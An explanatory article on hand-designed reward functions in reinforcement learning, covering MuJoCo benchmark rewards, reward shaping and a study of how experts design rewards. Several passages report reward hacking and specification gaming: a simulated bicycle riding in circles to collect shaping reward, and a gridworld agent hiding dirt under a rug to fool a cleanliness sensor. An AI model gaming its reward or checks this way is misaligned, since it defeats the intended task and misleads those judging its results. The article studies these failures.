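# Hand-designed reward functions in reinforcement learning and methods that learn without them

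## What is a reward function, and what does one for a simulated robot look like?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error rather than by being shown the right actions. A formula called the reward function gives the agent a number after every action, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total of those numbers as large as possible. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play Go and video games, and controllers that make robots walk.

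In most reinforcement learning projects, a person writes the reward function. It determines what the agent learns, including any behaviour it rewards by accident. In response, some researchers look for better ways to write rewards, while others train agents with no task reward and see what behaviour appears. Both groups use the same mathematical framework and very often the same few simulated robots.

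### States, actions and return

Time runs in discrete steps. At step t the environment is in a state s_t, the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment moves to a new state s_{t+1}. The new state depends only on s_t and a_t, perhaps with some randomness. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, distinguishes the state, a complete description of the world, from an observation, which may leave things out. For a robot, the observation is typically a list of joint angles and velocities. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns the observation into an action, and today it is usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and a trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions along the way.

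The reward function R supplies one number per step:

r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

The agent's target is the return, the sum of these numbers over the episode. Usually a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps in the future counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Starting positions vary from episode to episode and most policies include some randomness, so a single episode is a noisy measure of a policy, and the quantity to maximise is the expected return:

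J(π) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + γ³ r_3 + … ]

where E is the average over all the trajectories that π might produce.

Many algorithms improve a policy by repeatedly estimating from experience how good it is, then using the estimate to choose a better one. For a robot, the network might output an average value for each motor command, to which the algorithm adds a little random noise. This noise provides the "trial" in trial and error. Suppose it makes the back leg push slightly harder than usual, and the return from that point on is higher than this policy normally gets. The algorithm then shifts the network's weights to make a harder push more likely in similar states. If the return is lower, it shifts them the other way. These updates can eventually turn random twitching into a gait, but they take a lot of repetition. In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis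 and Mehta (2019) trained each agent for 2 million steps with one standard algorithm, soft actor-critic.

The update's only information about what the task is for comes from the reward numbers, so anything the designer intended but left out of R doesn't affect which push becomes more likely.

### Four simulated bodies

In continuous control, an action is a list of real numbers, such as the torques at a robot's joints, rather than a choice from a finite list of moves as in a board game. Dividing each torque into a few levels would make the set of actions finite, but the set grows quickly with the number of joints. With only three levels per joint, a body with 17 torques has about 129 million possible actions at every step, so the policy outputs the real numbers directly.

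The standard test bodies run in a physics simulator called MuJoCo, and the Farama Foundation maintains them as part of Gymnasium, a software library. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner with a back leg and a front leg, driven by six torques at the thighs, shins and feet (Farama Foundation, *Half Cheetah*). The Hopper is simpler, with a torso on a single leg and three torques (Farama Foundation, *Hopper*). The Ant moves in three dimensions on four legs and stands 75 cm tall (Farama Foundation, *Ant*). The Humanoid has arms, legs and a torso, and is by far the largest of the four. Its observation contains 348 numbers, of which 45 are the positions and velocities of the body parts. The other 303 cover mass and inertia (130), velocities based on the centre of mass (78) and forces (95) (Farama Foundation, *Humanoid*).

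| Body | Numbers observed | Torques | Length of a step | Weight on forward speed | Bonus per step for staying up | Weight on control cost | What ends an episode early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 0.05 s | 1 | none | 0.1 | nothing |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 0.008 s | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | torso below 0.7 m, or tilted more than 0.2 radians |
| Ant | 105 | 8 | 0.05 s | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | torso height outside 0.2–1.0 m |
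| Humanoid | 348 | 17 | 0.015 s | 1.25 | 5 | 0.1 | torso height outside 1.0–2.0 m |

These are the default settings of version 5. An episode lasts 1,000 steps unless it ends early, which is 50 seconds of simulated time for HalfCheetah and 8 for the Hopper. By default, the policy also receives the body's velocity but not its position along the track, which encourages it to run the same way wherever it is.

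These simulated bodies date from around 2012. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* describes them as unrealistic and reports that current algorithms solve even the hardest of them. They matter because hundreds of papers, perhaps thousands, have used them, so much of what researchers know about rewards for moving bodies comes from their few reward formulas.

### The standard rewards, worked through

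HalfCheetah's reward has two terms:

reward = 1 × (forward speed) − 0.1 × (sum of the squared actions)

Forward speed is the distance the front tip of the body moved during the step, in metres, divided by the 0.05 seconds the step lasted. Running backwards makes it negative. The second term, the control cost, penalises large torques. Each of the six action values lies between −1 and 1, so the sum of their squares is at most 6 and the penalty is at most 0.6.

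Suppose the cheetah moves 0.15 m in one step, with six actions of 0.5, −0.5, 0.8, −0.2, 1.0 and 0. Its speed is 0.15 / 0.05 = 3 metres per second. The squares of the actions sum to 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.64 + 0.04 + 1 + 0 = 2.18, which makes the control cost 0.218. The reward for the step is 3 − 0.218 = 2.782. If every step went like this one, the undiscounted return for the episode would be 2,782 and the cheetah would have covered 150 m. The speed terms add up to the total distance divided by 0.05, so each metre forward adds 20 to the return, no matter when in the episode it comes. The reward has no term for posture, so a cheetah sliding on its back at the same speed with the same torques would get the same reward.

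The Humanoid can fall over in a way that matters, and its reward is longer:

reward = 5 + 1.25 × (forward speed) − 0.1 × (sum of the squared actions) − contact cost

The 5 is a bonus for each step on which the Humanoid counts as "healthy", meaning its torso is between 1 and 2 metres above the ground. The contact cost is 0.0000005 times the sum of the squared external forces on the body, up to a cap, and discourages violent impacts. Actions here lie between −0.4 and 0.4.

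Take a step in which the centre of mass moves 0.015 m forward, a speed of 1 metre per second. Let all 17 actions equal 0.2, so that their squares sum to 0.68, and let the squared contact forces sum to 100,000. The reward is

5 + 1.25 − 0.068 − 0.05 = 6.132

A Humanoid standing still with the same torques and contact forces would get 4.882, about four fifths as much. The Humanoid would have to run at 4 metres per second to get as much reward from speed as from the bonus.

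The formula has no penalty for falling, but a fall ends the episode, so the Humanoid collects no more bonuses. With effort and impacts as above, a policy that hurls the body forward at 3 metres per second and falls after 100 steps has an undiscounted return of about 860. Standing motionless for the full 1,000 steps returns about 4,880, and walking at 1 metre per second about 6,130. The ranking looks sensible, but it depends on the designer's choice of 5 for the bonus. With a bonus of zero, the policy that falls would return about 363, and standing still would return slightly less than zero.

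The code for these widely used benchmarks has not always matched the intended formula. According to the Farama Foundation's notes on version 5, some earlier versions gave the staying-up bonus on every step, whether or not the robot was healthy, and a bug in version 4 of the Humanoid kept the contact cost at zero. Correcting the bonus made learning faster.

### Intention, task metric and reward function

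"The objective" of such a system can mean at least three things. The first is what the designer intends, which is often vague and may exist only in the designer's head. The second is the task metric, such as metres covered, which the designer would use to judge a finished policy. The third is the reward function, the formula that computes the reward the agent learns from at each step.

In HalfCheetah, the goal, the metric and the reward are closely matched. The stated goal is to run forward as fast as possible, distance measures that well, and the reward is speed minus a small penalty for effort. Researchers also tend to report the return as the score, so the same quantity serves as both reward and metric.

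The gaps are clearer in a variant called Humanoid Standup, in which the robot has to get up off the floor. Faust and colleagues used the height reached as the metric. They searched automatically over the weights in the standard reward, training a new agent for each setting. In one search they kept the agent that reached the greatest height, and in another they kept the agent with the highest standard return. The agent chosen for return repeatedly jumped and fell, while the one chosen for height rose steadily to just above kneeling. Selecting for height worked better, though most people would hesitate to say that either agent stood up.

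The first gap, between intention and metric, exists because many things people care about can't be measured directly. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes how a designer gets from one to the other for a car. The designer starts with fundamental objectives, such as few collisions and little passenger discomfort, then looks for outcome variables to stand in for them, perhaps peak acceleration for collisions and a passenger satisfaction score for discomfort. The designer selects some of these variables as the terms of the reward and gives each a weight. Each stage can lose part of the original intention, and later stages don't restore it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises.

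The second gap, between metric and reward, has the learning algorithm in the middle of it. *RDA* (2026) captures this in a compact definition. Let I be an instruction describing the intended behaviour, E the environment, L the learning algorithm and S a score for how well a policy's behaviour matches the instruction. The best reward function is then

R* = the R that maximises S( L(E, R), I )

Under this definition, nobody can judge a reward function just by reading it, because its quality depends on the policy that a particular algorithm learns from it. A formula that works with one algorithm may fail with another. Knox and colleagues are wary of designing rewards this way. They advise writing the true reward independently of any particular learner and tuning only the extra terms that exist solely to help the learner. The disagreement is partly about whether "reward" should mean a statement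 of the goal or a teaching signal.

Reinforcement learning rests on the "reward hypothesis", which holds that maximising the expected sum of a single number can express any goal. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) points out that the hypothesis gives no method for finding that number, and that the person who understands the task is often not the person who writes its reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) goes further and proposes that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, reliable in the situations the designer was thinking of and doubtful elsewhere.

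### Sparse and dense rewards

The most literal way to express a goal is to reward only success, which gives a sparse reward. A dense reward, such as HalfCheetah's, gives graded feedback at nearly every step.

A sparse reward stays close to the designer's intention, but an agent may learn nothing from it. For Humanoid Standup, the agent would receive a sparse reward only when the body stands about 1.4 m tall. Few agents ever reach that height, according to the appendix to *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, and every near miss scores the same as lying on the floor. If all the early episodes return zero, the algorithm has no better and worse attempts to compare, so it cannot start improving. Rewarding height at each step fixes this, since rising from 0.3 m to 0.4 m now increases the reward, but it also builds in the designer's assumption about what progress looks like. Adding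 reward for intermediate behaviour to speed up learning is called reward shaping. If the assumption is wrong, the agent may learn to collect the extra reward at the expense of the task, which is one form of reward hacking.

Yu, Wu and Ke (2025), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, argue that reward functions are hard to design because they must both define the goal and guide the learner towards it. In their method, pass-fail tests on a whole trajectory define success, and graded "indicative" tests provide the guidance. The system uses the test results to learn a reward that favours trajectories closer to passing every test. On a standard set of simulated control tasks, this method matched or beat handwritten rewards, though people still have to write the tests.

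### Where the number can come from

Researchers still commonly write the formula by hand, and they rarely get it right the first time. According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), most practitioners train an agent, look at what it does, change the reward and train again. Alternatively, an algorithm can fit a reward function to people's judgements about which of two trajectories is better, or infer one from expert demonstrations, and a language model can write one from a description of the task.

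An intrinsic reward is computed from the agent's own experience rather than from a task, for example from how much the current state differs from the states it has visited before. If this reward replaces speed minus effort in HalfCheetah, the agent still chooses torques and learns from the reward in the same way. But running forward is now only one of many ways to reach an unfamiliar state, along with running backward, flipping over and standing on its head. Some methods aim to learn such behaviours as separate skills, which a designer can later try on a task that has a reward.

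## Why is it hard to write a reward for a moving body?

The simplest reward for a walking robot is 1 when it reaches the far wall and 0 at every other step, but a robot with many joints will hardly ever earn it, because an untrained policy sends more or less random commands to the joints and the body soon falls over. Even if the wall were only ten paces away and random commands had a one in ten chance of producing each pace without a fall, only one episode in ten billion would succeed. All the others would return 0 and, as in Humanoid Standup, leave the algorithm nothing to compare. With a small reward for every pace, about one episode in ten would contain something to learn from.

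How much a sparse reward hurts learning depends on the task and the algorithm. In *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control*, Yi, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a lifting task with a sparse reward, starting from an untrained action network. With a standard update rule, the trained arm succeeded 73% of the time. With a more cautious rule, which limits how sharply the policy turns away from actions that did badly, it succeeded only 7% of the time, although the cautious rule had worked better for walking robots with dense rewards. Designers add terms to the reward for a two-legged robot because it is very unlikely to walk across a room by accident, whereas an arm fixed to a table can at least bump into the object.

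### A walking reward, term by term

Two rewards from 2026 show what designers add. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (Niu, Fang et al., 2026) trained a controller for the 15 leg and waist joints of a humanoid that handles objects. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai et al., 2026) trained a four-legged robot with an arm on its back to keep working after a motor fails. The table's last row comes from an older reward for a running humanoid, which *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim et al., 2023) published with all its weights. A star marks the value the operator commanded.

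| Term | Formula | Weight | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal velocity | exp(−‖v − v*‖² / σ²) | 1.0 | Zhong and colleagues; Niu and colleagues |
| Turning rate | exp(−(ω − ω*)² / σ) | 0.5 | Zhong and colleagues |
| Torso height | exp(−(h − h*)² / σ²) | 1.0 | Niu and colleagues |
| Torso pitch | exp(−(θ − θ*)² / σ²) | 1.5 | Niu and colleagues |
| Bouncing | (vertical speed)² | −0.02 | Zhong and colleagues |
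| Rocking | (roll rate)² + (pitch rate)² | −0.001 | Zhong and colleagues |
| Torque | sum of squared joint torques | −0.0001 | Zhong and colleagues |
| Action rate | ‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖² | −0.01 | Niu and colleagues |
| Termination | 1 on a fall, self-collision or loss of control | −100 | Jeon and colleagues |

The velocity term defines the task. HalfCheetah earns more the faster it runs, but a useful robot has to go at the speed someone asks for. The exponential equals 1 when the actual and requested speeds match and shrinks towards 0 as the difference between them grows, at a rate set by the constant σ. With the quadruped's σ of 0.25, an error of 0.1 metres per second earns 0.85, an error of 0.25 earns 0.37 and an error of 0.5 earns 0.02. If σ is too small, nearly every early attempt scores close to zero and the reward is practically sparse again. If σ is too large, large errors still earn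 a high reward. Even with σ at 0.25, a robot told to walk at 0.2 metres per second earns 0.53 for standing still.

The velocity term doesn't constrain the feet, so a robot can match the commanded speed by shuffling, skating or hopping, and designers usually add a term against each. To discourage shuffling, a common foot air time term adds reward each time a foot lands, equal to the number of seconds the foot spent off the ground minus a target, often around half a second. Quick, shuffling steps therefore lose reward and longer strides gain it. Zhong and colleagues instead reward the swinging foot for clearing the ground. Niu and colleagues discourage hopping by subtracting reward whenever neither foot touches the floor, and skating with a foot slip term that penalises any movement of a foot while it is in contact with the ground. Skating is a problem because it depends on the simulator's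 friction, which a real floor may not match.

The action rate term discourages jerky commands. If all 15 of the humanoid's outputs change by 0.1 from one step to the next, the squares sum to 0.15 and the penalty is 0.0015, which hardly matters. If they all change by 1, the penalty is 0.15, or 15% of the velocity reward. The torque term works the same way. With 10 newton-metres at each of the quadruped's 12 leg joints, the penalty is 0.12 per step. At 20 newton-metres it is 0.48, nearly half the reward for perfect velocity tracking.

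Designers often add posture terms to a reward after seeing the robot move oddly. Jeon and colleagues first trained their humanoid without any, and it learned to run with its legs turned inward. They think this stance gave the robot more sideways stability early in training, when the main goal was to avoid falling. The stance persisted, and it seemed to hurt the robot's performance in fast turns. Adding a reward for keeping the hips pointed straight ahead removed it.

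The reward gives 10 for perfect velocity tracking and 5 for perfect turning at each time step, so the termination penalty of −100 cancels less than seven good time steps, or 0.07 seconds of running. Most of what the robot loses by falling is the reward it can no longer collect. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Jeon and colleagues used, perfect tracking from now on is worth up to 15 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,500.

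The same calculation gives the opposite result for an unskilled policy. Suppose it tracks badly and incurs such large penalties that its average reward is −2 per step. Continuing is then worth about −2 / (1 − 0.99) = −200, while falling over immediately brings a penalty of only 100, so it is better to fall. A bonus for each step spent upright, like the one in the standard Humanoid reward, is partly meant to prevent this.

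### How the weights decide the gait

Even with the right terms, the weights can change which behaviour is best. Take a robot that can do three things. Per step, standing has speed 0 and effort 0, walking has speed 1 and effort 4, and running has speed 3 and effort 20. The reward is

reward = speed − w × effort

| w | Standing | Walking | Running | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | running |
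| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.0 | walking |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | −3.0 | standing still |

All three rewards could be described as "go fast and don't waste energy." The behaviour that earns the most reward also changes abruptly, from running to walking at w = 0.125 and from walking to standing at w = 0.25. Between those two values, changing the weight doesn't affect which behaviour is best, but raising it slightly past 0.25 produces a robot that doesn't move.

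A weight that suits a finished policy may also be too high early in training. Suppose an early attempt at walking takes the same effort, 4, but reaches a speed of only 0.3. At w = 0.2 it scores 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, worse than standing, so the algorithm learns to stand still and may never reach the skilled walk that scores 0.2. At w = 0.05 the same attempt scores +0.1, better than standing. Designers can therefore start with small penalties and raise them as the robot improves, which practitioners call a curriculum.

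With more terms, the designer can't test every combination of weights. Twenty weights with three candidate values each give about 3.5 billion possible reward functions. At 15 minutes per training run, one machine would need roughly 100,000 years to try them all.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The best-known case of a reward term that was meant to help but went wrong involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance the bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. They report that the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, in a passage quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016).

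Suppose the goal is 1,000 m away and the bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer, with no penalty for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points. If the bicycle instead rides in a circle with a radius of 30 m, it gets about 60 m closer to the goal during half of each lap and about 60 m further away during the other half, so each lap earns about 60 points. After 17 laps it has about 1,020 points, and it can keep circling to earn more.

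The remedy is to subtract for retreat exactly what the agent gained for approach. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form. The designer picks a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, such as minus the distance to the goal. For each move from a state s to the next state s′, the agent then receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

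F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. To see what this does to the return, write out the discounted sum of the extra terms over an episode of T steps:

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s_1) and the second contributes −γΦ(s_1), so they cancel. The same happens with γ²Φ(s_2) and every later potential except the last. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping, and what remains is

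γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The designer can remove the first part by setting the potential of every final state to 0. If the episode never ends, the first part vanishes anyway as long as Φ is bounded, because γ^T goes to 0. The remaining part, −Φ(s_0), depends only on where the episode started. It shifts every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the ranking of policies, including which one is best, doesn't change.

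Klassen illustrates this with a small undiscounted example in which a bicycle moves along a line of four positions to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and the final move from the last position to the goal gives 100. One version of the reward adds 3 for every move in the right direction. The other assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the positions and 9 to the goal. A detour here means moving one position forward and then back before riding on.

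| Route | Original reward | With +3 for each forward move | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One detour first | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten detours first | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the simple bonus, every detour gains a point, so the agent scores highest by never reaching the goal. With potentials, the backward move loses 1 + 3 = 4 points and a detour loses 2 points, as it did originally. Each total in the last column is higher than the original by 9, the goal's potential minus the start's.

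Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other addition to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that learn a table of how good each action is, adding F has the same effect on the updates as starting the table from values based on Φ. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are promising. A good guess speeds up learning, and experience can correct a bad one, whereas a direct bonus stays in the reward permanently.

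Potential-based shaping brought only modest gains when Jeon and colleagues tested it on a simulated humanoid with ten controlled joints. They compared three rewards: a basic reward, the basic reward plus three direct terms for upright posture, height and leg position, and the basic reward plus the same three terms turned into potentials. They trained each version ten times, with 4,096 simulated robots running in parallel. Each training run covered about 98 million steps, or 11 days of robot experience, and took about half an hour. All three versions learned to run about equally well. With the potentials, the robots learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher, and the variance between training runs was about half as large (0.95, against 1.9 for the direct terms and 2.0 for the basic reward).

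The larger benefit was easier tuning, because results depended much less on the weights of the potential terms. A direct posture term adds its full value to the reward at every step, and in training the robots quickly maximised these terms, probably by giving up some velocity. A potential term adds or subtracts reward only when the posture changes. Once the robot runs steadily, these gains and losses average out to about zero, so doubling the weight changes the average reward very little.

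Jeon and colleagues also had to depart from the theorem to make the method work. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of minus the distance to the goal, a robot standing still 1,000 m away receives −990 + 1,000 = +10 per step. Moving a metre closer gives 10.99 and moving a metre away gives 9.01. Over an endless episode the shaping terms still cancel as they should, but for a learner with poor estimates of future rewards, they act mostly as a reward for being far away. Jeon and colleagues found training with the discounted form unstable and set γ to 1 inside the shaping term only. The cancellation is then incomplete and leaves an ordinary posture reward with a hundredth of the original weight, which is a small drawback.

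The guarantee also covers only the reward the designer wrote. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a sensor that counts the cells that look clean, excluding the bin's own cell. The agent could carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug, and Osei used potential-based shaping to guide it towards the dirt. After 500 training episodes, the agent scored 23 out of 24 on the sensor, but it had covered two cells and delivered no dirt to the bin. The shaping had left the best policy unchanged, and under that sensor hiding dirt was as good as removing it.

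### A short reward for a humanoid

Long rewards may not be necessary. In December 2025, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, noted that humanoid rewards often contain more than 20 terms, which makes tuning difficult and training brittle. They added a term only when they found they needed it and ended up with fewer than ten:

- rewards for matching the commanded velocity and turning rate
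- a term that guides the height of the swinging foot
- a penalty for straying far from a default pose
- penalties for feet that cross or are not parallel
- a reward for each step without a fall
- penalties for tilting the torso
- a penalty on the action rate

They used almost the same reward for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, and trained control of the whole body rather than the legs alone. The simulated robots walked on flat and rough ground. Every ten seconds they received a new target velocity, which was zero 20% of the time so they also learned to stand. The simulator pushed them every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version, and varied their mass, friction, motor response and control delay. On one consumer graphics card, both robots learned to follow velocity commands in 15 minutes, and the team then ran the policies on the physical machines. PPO,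 the usual algorithm for this work, took longer and struggled with the frequent pushes.

The fast algorithms explain the 15-minute training time but probably not the short reward, because Seo and colleagues report that the same terms also work with PPO. Other parts of the set-up serve purposes that reward terms often serve elsewhere. An episode ends as soon as anything except a foot touches the ground, which rules out crawling and kneeling without a separate penalty for each. The training data include mirrored copies of the robot's experience, which encourages a symmetrical walk. The penalties start small and grow as the robot stays up longer, so that early, clumsy attempts are not penalized too heavily. The range of each joint command depends on the joint's limits and its default position. The paper's ablations vary the algorithm and its settings rather than the reward, so they don't show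 how much each of these choices contributed.

A short reward does not guarantee a normal walk either. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two raters watched policies trained for HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Hand-scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. Yi and colleagues found that two types of policy network trained on the same walking rewards produced visibly different gaits. The few terms that Seo and colleagues kept for the feet and the default pose probably affect the gait a good deal.

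### The rest of the training environment

A designer who replaces reward terms with termination rules or joint limits is still shaping the robot's behaviour. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) call this environment shaping in *Position*. The term covers the reward, what the policy observes, what its outputs mean, which goals it practises, where episodes start and when they end. They argue that the need to tune all these parts by hand, rather than the learning algorithm, is the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning on new robot tasks.

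How an action is defined affects how the body moves, and this is easy to overlook. In the experiments of Jeon and colleagues, the policy outputs a target angle for each joint rather than a torque. A controller then pulls the joint towards the target with 30 newton-metres per radian of error, while damping the motion. A target 0.2 radians away produces a pull of 6 newton-metres, which weakens as the joint approaches it. A constant output therefore holds a pose, much as a spring would, and random noise around a standing pose makes the body wobble. If the outputs were raw torques, a constant output could drive a joint to its limit.

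Park and colleagues measured the effect of each design choice by undoing one at a time in well-tuned simulated tasks. They trained a new policy after each change and tested all the policies in a fully unshaped environment, where the reward is the task's own objective without helper terms. AllegroHand is a robot hand that turns an object.

| Design choice removed | Humanoid score | AllegroHand score |
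|---|---|---|
| None | 7,554 | 38,777 |
| Shaped reward | 5,237 | 0 |
| Shaped actions | 67 | 21,530 |
| Shaped observations | 0 | 2,114 |
| Early termination | 705 | 0 |
| Varied starting states | 5,735 | 0 |

The hand needed the shaped reward to learn. The humanoid kept about 70% of its score without it, but could hardly learn with raw torques or with the simulator's full, unprocessed state as its observation. So a good result with a simple reward is weak evidence that the task needed little human guidance, unless the other design choices are simple as well. Standard benchmarks come with most of these choices already made, and Park and colleagues argue that this makes them artificially easy.

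The choices also depend on one another. Park and colleagues started from unshaped versions of three tasks and improved one part at a time. The search could get stuck at settings where no single change helped, and escaping took two to four changes at once. They then tried Eureka, a system in which a language model writes and revises reward code, on a four-legged robot. Eureka scored 0.986 when it wrote only the reward and 0.967 when it wrote only the observations, about the same as the human designers' 0.973, but it scored only 0.196 when it wrote both.

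## How often do experts get the reward wrong?

Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then studied the rewards this process produces, first with hundreds of thousands of short training runs and then by watching 30 people design rewards. The task was small enough that they could compute the best policy for any reward, so they could tell whether poor performance came from the reward or the learning algorithm.

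### One reward, different learners

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It has a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. Under a good policy, the agent eats until it becomes thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back.

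The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so it consists of four numbers, in the order [hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]. The task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues let each number take one of nine values from −1 to 1 and threw out combinations that obviously favour staying at the water, which left 5,196 candidate rewards. For each one, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, which learns a table of how good each action is in each state, and added up the task metric over 2,000 training episodes. Then they changed one setting of the algorithm and repeated the experiment.

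If some rewards were simply better than others, the two rankings would be similar. Kendall's tau, which measures this similarity, is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The team also compared Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN), using 107 rewards written by participants in their later study.

| What changed | Rewards ranked | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
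| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO to DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C to DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN to Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C to Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

A tau of 0.07 means that, ignoring ties, the two settings agree on which of two rewards is better about 53.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. All 107 rewards in the lower rows make the right policy optimal, at least when food and water are close together, so obviously broken rewards can't explain the disagreement in those rows.

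Chance explains some of it. Ten training runs give only a rough average, so two rankings would differ somewhat even if nothing had changed. For example, with the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN agents averaged 232,055 steps fed over 5,000 episodes, and A2C agents averaged only 107. When the team trained 30 new agents with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap shrank by almost half but remained very large.

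Booth and colleagues call this problem overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data well and new data badly. Let a learning context be an algorithm, its settings and an environment, and let M be the task metric. A reward r₁ is overfit to a set of contexts D₁, drawn from a wider range D, if some other reward r₂ exists for which

E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁]  and  E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

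r₁ trains better agents where the designer tested it, but r₂ trains better agents overall. This matters most when researchers compare algorithms. If a team tunes the reward with its own algorithm and then runs a rival algorithm on the same reward, the rival is at a disadvantage. Removing a component from the team's algorithm may also worsen results only because the team tuned the reward with that component in place.

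Some rewards did well, unsurprisingly, because they were the task metric or a scaled and shifted version of it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best of the 5,196 rewards was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the task metric itself.

### Thirty people and one small grid

For the second part of the study, 30 people from four US research universities each spent an hour on Hungry Thirsty. They chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and tried to train the best agent they could, with a $10 bonus for finishing in the top ten. Calling them all experts is slightly generous, because the group included seven advanced undergraduates as well as 17 doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher, and passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify.

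Almost all of them (97%) added shaping, although every algorithm they could choose was able to learn from the plain task metric. They tried about four rewards each on average. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the task metric as the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water as far apart as possible, only 14 passed. The paper's summary describes the experts who wrote the other 16 (53%) as having failed to encode the task.

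Most of the failed rewards worked in easy layouts but not in hard ones. The participants knew that the reward had to work in every layout, but the positions of the food and water changed at random each time someone trained an agent. A participant who trained only three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing the food and water in opposite corners.

The study's other main finding, that 68% of experts overfitted their rewards, rests on weaker evidence. It covers the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. The team retrained agents on all of each person's rewards, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C instead of the person's own algorithm. A submission counted as overfit if any discarded reward beat it by 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode, with any of the three algorithms. For a person who had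 tried four rewards, that meant nine comparisons, any one of which was enough. Fifteen of the 22 submissions met the criterion. Some gaps were far larger than the threshold, and one participant submitted a reward that scored 1,031 with DDQN after discarding one that scored 138,092. The test shows that people often passed over a reward that would have worked better with some standard algorithm, but not that they had tuned their final reward to their own algorithm.

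### Grading states instead of adding them up

Booth and colleagues recorded what the participants said as they worked, and 83% of them at some point chose rewards by judging how good each state was. One person gave the worst state −1, the best state 1, and those in between "some arbitrary small value". Only 30% mentioned that the agent adds up the rewards, so its total depends on how long it spends in a state as well as on that state's reward.

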